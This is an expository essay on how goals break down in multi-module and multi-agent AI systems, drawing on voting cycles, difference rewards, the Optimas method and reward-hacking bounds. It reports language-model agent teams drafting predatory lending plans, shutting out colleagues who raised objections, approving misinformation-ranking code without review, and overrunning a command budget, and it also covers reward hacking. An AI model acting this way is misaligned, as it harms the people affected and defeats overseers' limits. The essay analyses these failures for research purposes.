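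An optimiser inside the system can exploit the mismatch between two forecasts. Suppose a trading module's score equals the value that the two forecasting modules place on its holdings, and both tickets cost 0.50 on the open market. The trading module can buy the pair for 1 and record it at 1.73. The pair will pay exactly 1, so the owner gains nothing, but the module's score rises by 0.73 with every pair. Training would reinforce this as soon as the module tried it. The same mechanism operates when an action module causes a belief module to make an error, but here neither forecast has to be implausible, because the gain in score comes from the mismatch between them.

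### Votes that go round in a circle

Modules can also disagree about what to do. Suppose the search, writing and checking modules of the hypothetical research assistant each rank three drafts, and the assistant follows the majority.

| Module | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Checking | C | A | B |

Two of the three modules prefer draft A to draft B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each module's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 can happen with human voters. An outside editor who charged a small fee for each change could replace A with C, then C with B, then B with A. The majority would approve every change, and the assistant would pay three fees to end up with its original draft.

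In the smallest case, if each module's ranking were drawn independently at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. But rankings in a designed system are not random, and modules built for competing targets might produce cycles more often.

Even when no outsider charges a fee, a cycle lets whoever sets the order of the votes determine which draft the assistant chooses. If the assistant compares draft A with B and then the winner with C, it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. A designer who set the order only for convenience would still have determined the result.

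### Committees whose members hold vetoes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* that a system made of parts with different preferences can avoid this kind of exploitation. Suppose the committee accepts a change only if at least one member gains and no member loses. A series of accepted changes can't return to the original draft, because some member would then have to be better off with the same draft. In the example, at least one module vetoes each change, so the editor collects no fees.

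Such a committee doesn't behave like an agent with a single ranking. It refuses to trade A for C or C for A. An agent that was indifferent between the two would give up C for a slightly improved version of A, but the committee would not, because the writing module would object. The committee's final choice therefore depends on where it started. Wentworth regarded this as a reason to model some systems, such as markets, as groups of agents with different goals rather than as single agents.

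A committee that never acts also avoids sure losses, so avoiding them is a weak standard. Suppose one edit would raise a report's accuracy by 3 points and lower its readability by 1, while another would do the reverse. An accuracy module vetoes the second edit and a readability module vetoes the first, although the two edits together would raise both scores by 2. In a 2023 follow-up, *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that members who foresee such missed gains have a reason to make agreements in advance, and that these agreements push the committee towards behaving like a single agent.

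The veto also protects the system only if each member evaluates the whole change. In the betting example, the module that uses the 84% figure rates its ticket as fairly priced, and so does the module that uses the 89% figure. Neither would veto the purchases unless it evaluated them together.

### Teams that do better business and worse ethics

A requirement can also be lost when modules are cooperating. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language-model agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The work comes from research programmes run by Anthropic and MATS. An "AI organization" here is a group of agents with different roles that exchange messages and share a goal.

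Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US federal agencies had punished companies. In one, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and its data showed that it earned most from poorer households and some minority communities. The consultancy had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another, and one agent drafted the final proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and simulated the discussion on its own.

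The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, and the second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. A project manager split the work into tickets, and coding agents completed them and approved one another's changes.

For the consulting tasks, seven language models gave each proposal separate grades from 1 to 7 for business value and ethics. The ethics rubric was based on Claude's constitution, the document of principles that Anthropic uses in training. The software tasks had direct measures, such as the number of views and the share of sepsis cases missed.

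With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent's average ethics score on the consulting tasks was 2.92 points higher than the organisation's. Refusals accounted for only about a fifth of this gap. The single agent refused more often, and a refusal earned nearly full marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Single agents that wrote a proposal averaged 5.75.

In response to the bank's request, one single agent declined to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested products that would improve customers' financial health. The graders gave its response 2 for business and 7 for ethics. One organisation proposed looking for customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000, offering them loans designed for repeated refinancing, and keeping records to defend the scheme to regulators. Its proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

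The graders were language models, so Shen and colleagues also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but still clear. Only one person rated each proposal, so the check didn't measure how far raters would have agreed.

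### How the requirement got lost

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found that agents with broad roles often raised ethical concerns. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, did those jobs without considering the wider plan. They ignored emails from the agents who objected and then left those agents off later emails, though nobody had told them to exclude anyone. An objection didn't help with a revenue forecast, so an agent working only on the forecast had little use for it.

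Some agents also added a caveat to a doubtful proposal instead of opposing it. The final text then contained both the harmful plan and the caveat, whereas a single agent given the same task tended to change the plan.

In one run of the news task, the team's documentation said the system should minimise misinformation, but the ranking code, which a different agent had written, put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Of the recommended articles, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% in a matching run by a single agent, and they attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million. These figures are consistent with either a misunderstanding about what a high score meant or a decision to trade truth for views. A misunderstanding looks more likely, since the ranking formula did not use views.

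Peer review did not reliably catch such problems. In another run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers mostly ran only the existing tests. Review helps only if the reviewer checks the requirement that the first agent dropped.

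### How much depends on the model

Shen and colleagues tried two changes that might have closed the gap. They did not test a dedicated safeguard, such as an agent that monitors the others, but they recommend testing one in future work.

The first change was to the organisation's structure. The 90 generated consultancies had between 3 and 16 agents, arranged as hierarchies, hubs, flat groups or random networks. The arrangement made little difference to ethics scores, but the scores fell as the share of agents prompted to ignore ethics rose.

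The second was to replace Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table shows how much higher or lower the organisation scored than the single agent, with every score rescaled from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
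| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The newer model almost closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks. On the news task, the gap stayed the same because single agents and organisations became more careful by the same amount. A few Opus 4.5 organisations still scored very low for ethics on two of the consulting tasks, which the averages don't show.

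The other three models gave mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large ethics gap, though its organisations did about as well at business as single agents unless their prompts told them to ignore ethics. With GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both scored low on ethics, and the single agents were at least as effective. GPT-5-Mini's organisations did worse at business because the agents often failed to send emails in the right format. Since OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published principles, and again found differences in only some scenarios.

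The paper's title is therefore too general. Shen and colleagues make a weaker claim in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, and add that not every organisation was less ethical than its single-agent counterpart. They also acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of work, that enforcement actions are an imperfect guide to what is wrong, and that their human raters were not ethicists.

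The two halves of the finding, one about competence and one about ethics, are also better read as a single shift along a trade-off than as separate discoveries. Shen and colleagues designed the software tasks so that no program could meet both targets, and in the consulting tasks, a proposal loses marks under the business rubric if it replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one. A system that moves towards one target will therefore usually move away from the other. The shift still matters, because the designers of a team might not know that dividing the work had caused it.

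### Limits that belong to nobody

It is easier to measure whether a team of agents broke a numerical limit than whether it broke an ethical principle. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team with a planner, an executor and a verifier that could run at most 20 commands between them. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but the team exceeded this limit in all five attempts, and in the example Heng describes, it ran about three times as many commands as allowed.

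The team exceeded the limit in all five attempts when no agent could see how many commands the others had used. It still did so in four of five after Heng showed it a live count, so missing information might not fully explain the failures. With five attempts per condition, the drop from five failures to four could be chance. The failures stopped only when the software that executed the commands kept the count and rejected the 21st. That change guaranteed there would be no failures, because the team could no longer break the rule.

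In other cases, an agent fails because it lacks information. Heng proves that an agent can always choose a valid action only if all the situations that look the same to it share at least one valid action. If k situations look identical and each needs a different action, no strategy can be right more than one time in k, on average. In a test with three such situations, a language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved between 12 and 17 tasks whether it reasoned for longer, split into roles or took a vote, while guessing would solve about 13.

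The theorem separates two explanations for a dropped requirement. If no agent has the relevant fact, more discussion cannot help. If some agent has it and the team still fails, the problem is how the team communicates or decides. The consultancies mostly fit the second explanation, because some agents had noticed the ethical problem and said so. Those who wrote the news program's documentation and ranking code also had the needed facts between them, but each worked without seeing the other's file.

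Heng concludes that a constraint shared by several agents needs an owner. This works well for a budget, because a program can count it. Nobody has an equally simple program to refuse the first unethical paragraph of a business proposal, so the owner in the consultancy would have to be another fallible judge.

The same pattern may affect properties other than ethics and budgets, such as corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a group can lack corrigibility even when every member has it.

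### Whether order matters more than the model

Shen and colleagues found that the model mattered much more than the organisation's structure. In their position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) instead argue that the pattern of communication between agents determines safety, and that better models do not solve the problem.

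Bajaj and colleagues tested four agents on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents took the roles of a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, and all ran on the same model. In one design, the agents responded in turn, each with access to the earlier responses, and the last one made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders. Approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

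The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. For small models, it reports approval rates from 67% to above 95% in one place and a spread of 59 percentage points in another. For large models, it gives spreads of both 14 points and more than 21 points. Any of these spreads would matter to an applicant, whose loan might depend on an engineer's arbitrary choice.

In the second design, the four agents judged each application separately and another agent combined their views. This removed the effect of order, but with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the system approved about 98% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates hardly differed between demographic groups, so the system looked fair, but it barely took risk into account. A 70-billion-parameter model in the same design approved 75% of applicants with low scores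 and 90% of those with high scores.

That comparison weakens the paper's strongest claim, because changing the model fixed the fault without any change to the communication pattern. Bajaj and colleagues reply that scale makes another problem worse. When large models spoke in turn, they agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake, whereas small models corrected about 20%. High agreement alone is weak evidence of deference, because copies of a capable model may reach the same answer independently. The shift in approval rates when the order changed is better evidence that later agents followed earlier ones.

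The two studies may not conflict, because they varied different things. Bajaj and colleagues changed who spoke first and who made the final decision. In Shen and colleagues' consultancies, the same kind of agent always wrote the final proposal, whatever the shape of the network. Structure may matter most when it changes who makes the final decision or whose view everyone hears first, as it does in a vote on three drafts.

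### Principles that conflict within one document

Priorities can conflict even within a single model. Developers write a specification of how the model should behave, and its principles sometimes support different responses. If a company asks how to charge different prices in richer and poorer regions, a principle of helping businesses succeed supports a full answer, while a principle of fairness supports caution. The model has access to both principles but lacks a rule for deciding between them.

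*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) searched for such conflicts systematically. The researchers, most of them connected with Anthropic, started from a list of 3,307 values and generated more than 300,000 requests that each forced a choice between two values. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly on more than 70,000 requests.

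Models from different companies might disagree just because their developers want different things. A more direct test checked OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own specification. The models were 5 to 13 times as likely to all break the specification on requests that produced strong disagreement as on other requests. Some of the specification's principles contradicted each other, so any answer would have broken one of them. Others were vague enough that the AI judges assessing the answers disagreed about what counted as compliance.

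Disagreement between models therefore helps developers find where a specification needs work, though it misses conflicts that every model resolves in the same wrong way. Developers can repair a conflict by stating which principle takes priority, but they can't do this for every pair of principles. The 3,307 values alone form about 5.5 million pairs, and the right priority within a pair may change with the request.

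## When improving each module improves the whole

Developers can sometimes prevent conflicts between modules by choosing a score for each module that is aligned with the system's global score. The two scores are aligned if, when one module changes what it does and the others stay the same, any change that raises the module's score also raises the global score, or at least doesn't lower it. This property is called local-global alignment. It is useful because developers can't settle millions of conflicts between values one by one.

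A correlation between the two scores is a weaker property. In *OPTIMAS*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) measured both scores for a module that retrieves passages for a question-answering system.

| Passages retrieved | Module's score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4247 | 0.3398 |
| 2 | 0.5578 | 0.3493 |
| 3 | 0.5695 | 0.3325 |
| 5 | 0.6124 | 0.3598 |
| 10 | 0.6117 | 0.3645 |
| 15 | 0.5949 | 0.3568 |
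| 25 | 0.5123 | 0.3465 |

The correlation is 0.63, and the two scores rank 17 of the 21 pairs of settings in the same order. But going from 10 passages to 5, or from 2 to 3, raises the module's score and lowers the global score. These losses are small and may be noise, but they illustrate how correlation differs from alignment, since correlation describes changes on average and alignment must hold for every change.

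Telling every module the same goal is even less of a guarantee that improving each one will improve the whole. The agents in the "AI Organizations" study shared a goal, but those with narrow jobs still ignored their colleagues' ethical objections.

Even when modules have a real common interest, improving one of them may not improve the whole. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer give the example of rush-hour traffic, where the global score is total travel time. If every journey became faster, that total would fall. But each driver controls only one car, and joining a crowded motorway can shorten that driver's journey while lengthening everyone else's.

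### Factoredness and the difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer therefore consider changes by one module at a time. They call a system factored if, whenever one module changes on its own, its score and the global score both rise, both fall or both stay the same. This is slightly stricter than the definition above, because a module score that never changes would satisfy the earlier definition.

They prove that a system is factored exactly when each module's score depends only on the global score and on things the module doesn't control, and rises with the global score. The simplest way to achieve this is to give every module the global score itself, but that makes learning slow in a large system. Suppose each of 100 modules randomly adds 1 to the global score or subtracts 1. One module's choice changes the global score by 2, while the other 99 produce random variation with a standard deviation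 of about 10. The module would need about 200 trials of each action before the difference was twice its standard error.

The difference reward removes most of this noise:

difference reward = global score − global score without the module's contribution

The second term doesn't depend on what the module does, so any change in its behaviour alters the difference reward and the global score by the same amount. In the example above, subtracting the second term cancels the effect of the other 99 modules, so one trial of each action is enough. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never lived. If later modules react to the module's output, the designer must also remove or recompute their reactions, or the second term will still depend on the module's action.

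In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert tested these rewards on 100 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, and the aim was to bring the set's average error close to zero. Agents that received the global score learned poorly. The best results came from a variant of the difference reward that subtracts the average score over the agent's possible actions. A simple search that kept any improvement did better than the global score but worse than this variant, and with 1,000 devices its error was up to twenty times the variant's. The runs lasted only 200 steps, which favours rewards that agents can learn from quickly.

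A score that depended only on a module's own action would contain no noise from other modules, but it usually couldn't be aligned. For example, if two modules must use the same unit of length, nobody can score one module's choice of metres without knowing which unit the other chose.

Difference rewards can also undervalue modules that back one another up. If two checking modules catch the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of zero. A designer who removed both for that reason would leave those errors uncaught. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that operates Android apps. A group of supporting mechanisms raised a single agent's success rate by 11.7 percentage points, but removing any one of them from the full multi-agent system made no significant difference.

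### Two modules and one shared tool

Suppose two modules can each call a shared tool once, with a penalty of 1.5 per call. If only one module calls, the call yields 3. If both call, they yield only 4 in total, because the calls partly duplicate each other, and each module gets 2. A module that doesn't call earns nothing under either reward.

| Other module | Own profit from calling | Difference reward from calling | System's total if this module calls | System's total if it doesn't |
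|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't call | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Calls | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If each module's reward is its own profit, calling is always profitable, so both modules call and their total profit is 1. The second caller adds only 1 to the yield, which is less than the call costs, but it still makes a profit because it also takes 1 from the first caller's share. With difference rewards, the second caller's reward would be −0.5, so only one module calls and the total profit is 1.5.

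The difference rewards don't determine which module should call. If both modules start without calling and update simultaneously, both will begin to call, then both will stop, and so on. Updating them one at a time prevents this.

Game theorists would call this a potential game. It has a single function, the potential, and whenever any one player changes its action, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (2015) explains that difference rewards always produce a potential game whose potential is the global score. If the number of actions is finite, improvements made one at a time must eventually stop, because each one raises the potential. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) adds that the best joint choice is always stable, meaning that no module can gain by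 changing its action alone.

In a potential game, improving each module may not improve the whole, because the potential may differ from the system's total. The shared-tool game is also a potential game when each module earns its own profit. Its potential is 0 if neither module calls, 1.5 if one does and 2 if both do. Each module that starts calling raises the potential, but when both call, the system's total is lower than it could be.

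### Learning a separate reward for each module

To calculate a difference reward, designers need the global score with and without a module's contribution. In a chain of language models, this may mean running the system again for every output they want to judge. Optimas reduces the number of runs by giving each module a "local reward", a model trained to predict which of the module's outputs will lead to better final results.

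To train a module's local reward, Optimas runs the system up to that module and samples two outputs from it. It then runs the later modules several times on each output, averages the global scores, and marks the output with the higher average as preferred. The local reward learns from these pairs through the same Bradley–Terry loss that engineers use for human preferences. All the local rewards share one Llama 3 language model with 8 billion parameters, but each has its own output layer.

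Wu, Sarthi and colleagues define alignment by comparing two outputs that a module could give to the same input. If the local reward scores the first at least as high as the second, the expected global score with the first must also be at least as high. Outputs with equal local scores must therefore lead to equal expected global scores, so a constant local reward is aligned only if the module's choice of output doesn't affect the expected global score.

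This alignment decays as the system changes. Suppose a writing module can use only five passages well, so the search module's local reward learns to favour short lists. If a new prompt lets the writing module use twenty passages, that preference is out of date. An update can also give modules later in the chain inputs unlike those in their local rewards' training data.

Optimas therefore alternates between improving modules and updating their rewards. In each round, it picks a module at random and improves it according to its local reward:

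- For a prompt, it tries several versions and keeps the one with the highest average local reward.
- For a model with trainable weights, it runs a few steps of PPO.
- For a setting such as the choice of language model, it samples options, with higher-scoring ones more likely.

It then tests the whole system on 20 held-out inputs and keeps the change only if the global score rises. After accepting a change, it collects a small batch of new output pairs and trains the local rewards on these and stored older pairs.

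### How much Optimas gained

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with three to five modules. The global score was accuracy for two of them. For the other three, it measured how high the right item ranked, how well the answer's words matched the reference, or how many programs passed their tests.

| Task | Unoptimised system | Best other method | Optimas | Reported gain |
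|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a shopper's next item (Amazon) | 21.21 | 21.89 | 24.24 | 14.3% |
| Medical questions (PubMedQA) | 57.46 | 67.93 | 69.13 | 1.8% |
| Biomedical search (STaRK-Prime) | 40.73 | 41.40 | 50.54 | 22.1% |
| Questions that need several sources (HotpotQA) | 33.80 | 44.90 | 50.48 | 12.4% |
| Writing programs (BigCodeBench) | 36.67 | 35.71 | 38.92 | 9.0% |

The reported gains average 11.92%. This is slightly too high, because two of them aren't measured against the best alternative. The Amazon gain is measured against the unoptimised system, although another method outperformed that system, and the BigCodeBench gain is measured against a method that did worse than the unoptimised system. Measuring every gain against the best alternative lowers the average to about 10.6%.

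Some of the test sets were also small. Optimas's lead over the unoptimised Amazon system was three shoppers out of 99. In a separate check on HotpotQA, the final score was 0.28, 0.19, 0.30 and 0.24 when Optimas tried 3, 5, 7 and 10 prompts per step. These scores show no trend, which suggests that results vary a lot from run to run.

Better alignment may not explain the whole gain. On the Amazon task, the two rival prompt-optimisation methods changed only the last module's prompt, while Optimas also retrained two models. More direct evidence that alignment helps comes from a test in which the researchers optimised one module with local rewards of varying quality. Rewards that ranked outputs more accurately generally led to higher global scores.

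The local rewards agreed with the global score on 78% of output pairs on average, ranging from 65% for PubMedQA to 91% for BigCodeBench. A general-purpose language model that judged the outputs from 20 examples did no better than chance. The learned rewards are therefore useful but only approximately aligned, so the paper's abstract goes too far in describing the method as "ensuring that local improvements consistently lead to performance gains".

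Averaging a local reward over inputs could lead Optimas to accept a change that lowers the global score, even if the reward ranked every pair correctly. Suppose a new prompt changes the local reward by +5 on one input and −1 on another, while the global score changes by +0.1 and −0.5. The ranking is right both times, but the average local reward rises by 2 and the average global score falls by 0.2. One lemma in the paper does not account for this case, because its proof assumes that a higher average local reward means a reward at least as high on almost every input.

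The problem disappears if the local reward is proportional to the expected global score. The paper proves that ideal training achieves this when the noise in the labels follows the Bradley–Terry model. Labels that always favour the better output don't show how much better it is. A difference reward avoids the problem because it changes by exactly the same amount as the global score.

Optimas's check on 20 inputs catches some of these mistakes but is noisy. A change that fixes 10% of inputs and breaks another 10% has no overall effect, but it would still pass the check about 40% of the time. Optimas also reuses its held-out inputs, so the final system's score on them tends to be too high (the winner's curse).

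### When no single change helps

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a component-wise maximum, a state in which no change to a single module can raise the global score. The proof assumes that each update finds the best setting for its module, and that there is only one such setting for any given state of the other modules.

A component-wise maximum can be well below the best joint choice. Suppose a search module can send its results as plain text or as a table, and a writing module's prompt can expect either format. The table below shows the share of questions the system answers correctly.

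| | Writer expects plain text | Writer expects a table |
|---|---|---|
| **Search sends plain text** | 60% | 20% |
| **Search sends a table** | 20% | 80% |

If the system starts with plain text in both places, changing either module alone cuts accuracy to 20%. Optimas would reject each change and stay at 60%, although making both would raise accuracy to 80%. This could happen even with perfectly aligned local rewards, because alignment only concerns changes to one module at a time. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the best overall result, and note that this limitation is common in optimisation.

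Designers can test changes to several modules at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five modules with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations in all. From any starting point, there are 45 ways to change one module and 810 ways to change exactly two. Pairs that share a format or convention are a sensible place to start, because those modules are the most likely to need changing together.

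In 2002, Adrian Vetta proved that with difference rewards, every stable outcome reaches at least half of the best possible global score, provided that extra contributions never lower the score and bring diminishing returns. *Compensation Design* (2026) treats this result as a central reference point for designing rewards. The plain-text example doesn't meet Vetta's conditions, because the second change is valuable only after the first.

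When neither module can gain by changing alone, the total can be as low as half the best possible. Suppose search module A can fetch page X or page Y, each worth 1, while module B can fetch only X. If A fetches X and B does nothing, the total is 1 and neither module can gain by changing alone. The best total is 2, with A fetching Y and B fetching X. But the poor outcome is fragile, because B could also fetch X without losing anything, and A would then gain by switching to Y.

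*When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) points out that giving every module the global score leads to the same stable outcomes as difference rewards, and therefore the same worst case. Difference rewards make learning easier but don't improve the worst case, although some other reward rules do.

A worst-case guarantee may also poorly predict how learning modules will behave. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, study congestion games, in which players compete for shared resources. They prove that gradual learning tends to move away from the stable outcomes on which the standard worst-case bounds are based. But they also prove that when many players learn in large steps, their behaviour can become chaotic, and average costs can be far higher than at any stable outcome.

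### Perfecting one module while another stays flawed

Improving a module by its own standard, such as the accuracy of its forecasts, does not always help the system, though engineers often assume it will. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If the best possible result requires several conditions and one of them cannot be met, satisfying all the others is generally no longer the best policy.

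*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's example of an economy with three sectors. The first is competitive, the second is a monopoly that nobody can change, and the third is a monopoly that the government regulates. In an ideal economy, the regulated firm would charge what it costs to produce one more unit. With the other monopoly in place, it should generally charge more.

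Improving one module can make the whole system worse if its errors were cancelling out another module's. Suppose a shop's forecasting module underestimates demand by 20%, and its ordering module orders 25% more than the forecast. If customers want 100 items, the forecast is 80 and the shop orders 100. If an engineer corrects only the ordering module, so that it follows the forecast exactly, the shop will be 20 items short. Correcting only the forecast would lead the shop to order 125. The shop orders the right amount only if the engineer corrects both modules or neither.

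The theorem doesn't imply that improving a module usually does harm. If the global score is a sum of separate terms, one for each module, perfecting any module helps whatever state the others are in. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* argues that the theorem's mathematics applies well beyond economics, but that its implications in any field are more specific than people usually assume. Designers therefore need to check how their modules interact to know whether the theorem matters.

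Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, found that improving one model in a vision system for self-driving cars could make another perform worse. The first model compared images from two cameras to estimate how far away objects were, and others used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. Training the first model with a different loss reduced its average test error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the average precision of one car detector fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after the researchers retrained it on the new estimates.

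The paper attributes the fall to a mismatch between the two measures. The new distance model was better at close range and worse at long range, and most of the cars were far away. With perfect distance information, the detector's precision was 68.06, so more accurate estimates at long range could help a great deal.

One pedestrian detector's precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64 for another reason. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved, but the detector was also trained on more distant people, for whom the estimates had become noisier. When the researchers trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. A better module may therefore help only if engineers also change how they train the modules that depend on it.

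Similar effects can occur between AI systems in different firms. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* gives a two-sector example in which a small charge on AI capacity raises human welfare in one sector and lowers it in the other. Expanding AI in the second sector makes the first sector's product relatively scarce and more valuable, so the first sector's agents divert less capacity to unauthorised tasks. A charge that discourages this expansion removes some of the benefit.

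### When the global score is wrong

Factoredness, difference rewards and Optimas all take the global score as given. The second-best theorem likewise assumes that designers know what the best result would be. If the global score is only a proxy, modules aligned with it will reproduce its flaws.

In Optimas, for example, the global score for HotpotQA was F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Curie" scores 1, while "It was Marie Curie" scores 0.67 because half of its words are extra. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues found that the answering module's learned local reward favoured short answers, and that the optimised prompt explicitly limited their length. They present this as evidence that local rewards are easy to interpret. It also shows that local rewards can reproduce F1's bias towards short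 answers, whether or not users prefer them.

The shared-tool example shows how a flawed global score can cancel the benefit of alignment. Suppose the global score counts the yield of two calls as 5 when it is really 4. The measured total is then 2 if both modules call and 1.5 if only one does, so the second caller's difference reward is 0.5. Both modules therefore call, and the true total is 1, the same as when each module pursued its own profit.

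## Safeguards that keep a learned score useful

Aligning every module with a flawed global score only passes the flaw on to the modules, so designers also need ways to keep the score useful. Such safeguards guarantee that a certain amount of optimisation is safe, provided certain assumptions hold. The guarantee is of little use if designers must be able to measure the true objective to check those assumptions.

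### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually pick a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. Among human drivers, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r, above zero, with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In the paper's traffic simulator, self-driving cars that learned to raise the average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the slip roads hardly moved.

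Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, each in standard deviations of its own reward. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of the new policy's probability of a state-action pair to the reference policy's, averaged over the pairs the new policy produces, minus 1.

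We can test the bound on the earlier example in which one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw. If exploits score 5, the correlation is 0.9823, so √(1 − r²) is 0.1873. For best-of-1,000, the proxy gain is 4.30 and the square root of χ² is 21.6. The guaranteed gain is therefore (4.30 − 0.1873 × 21.6) / 0.9823, or 0.26.

| Draws | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
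| 10 | 1.55 | 4.3 | 1.18 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 2.71 | 49 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 | 4.30 | 467 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 4.94 | 999 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The bound holds in every row and is almost exact in the last. Designers can use it to determine when they are sure to do better than the reference policy, but it doesn't rule out over-optimisation. The true gain falls as the number of draws rises from 100 to 1,000, even though the guarantee stays positive.

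The weak point of this guarantee is the correlation r, which the designers have to estimate. If they rounded it to 0.98, the guarantee for 1,000 draws would drop to zero. Overestimating r is the more dangerous error. A sample of 500 labelled answers has a 61% chance of containing no exploit, in which case the estimated correlation would be exactly 1 and the guarantee would equal the whole proxy gain at any number of draws.

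### Why the penalty covers visits and uses chi-squared

The usual KL penalty compares the trained policy's choices of action with the reference policy's. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated insulin pump to show why this can fail. The proxy counts the cost of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less at each step. Its choices stay close to the reference policy's, but the small differences add up and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range. A penalty based on the states visited would catch this. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can give a lower limit on true reward. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one answer to one prompt, but not for an agent that acts over many steps.

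Chi-squared divergence matters because it grows with the probability ratio, while KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The two policies in the earlier heavy-tailed example had KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

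| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

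The evidence for penalising divergence in visited states is stronger than the evidence for measuring that divergence with chi-squared. On the pandemic task, KL divergence between visited states scored best, at −10.2, and chi-squared's lead of 0.1 on the chat model is smaller than the variation between runs. The chat model's "true" reward came from a larger reward model, which the researchers found a policy could also hack. The figures also use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, and a designer could not see that reward.

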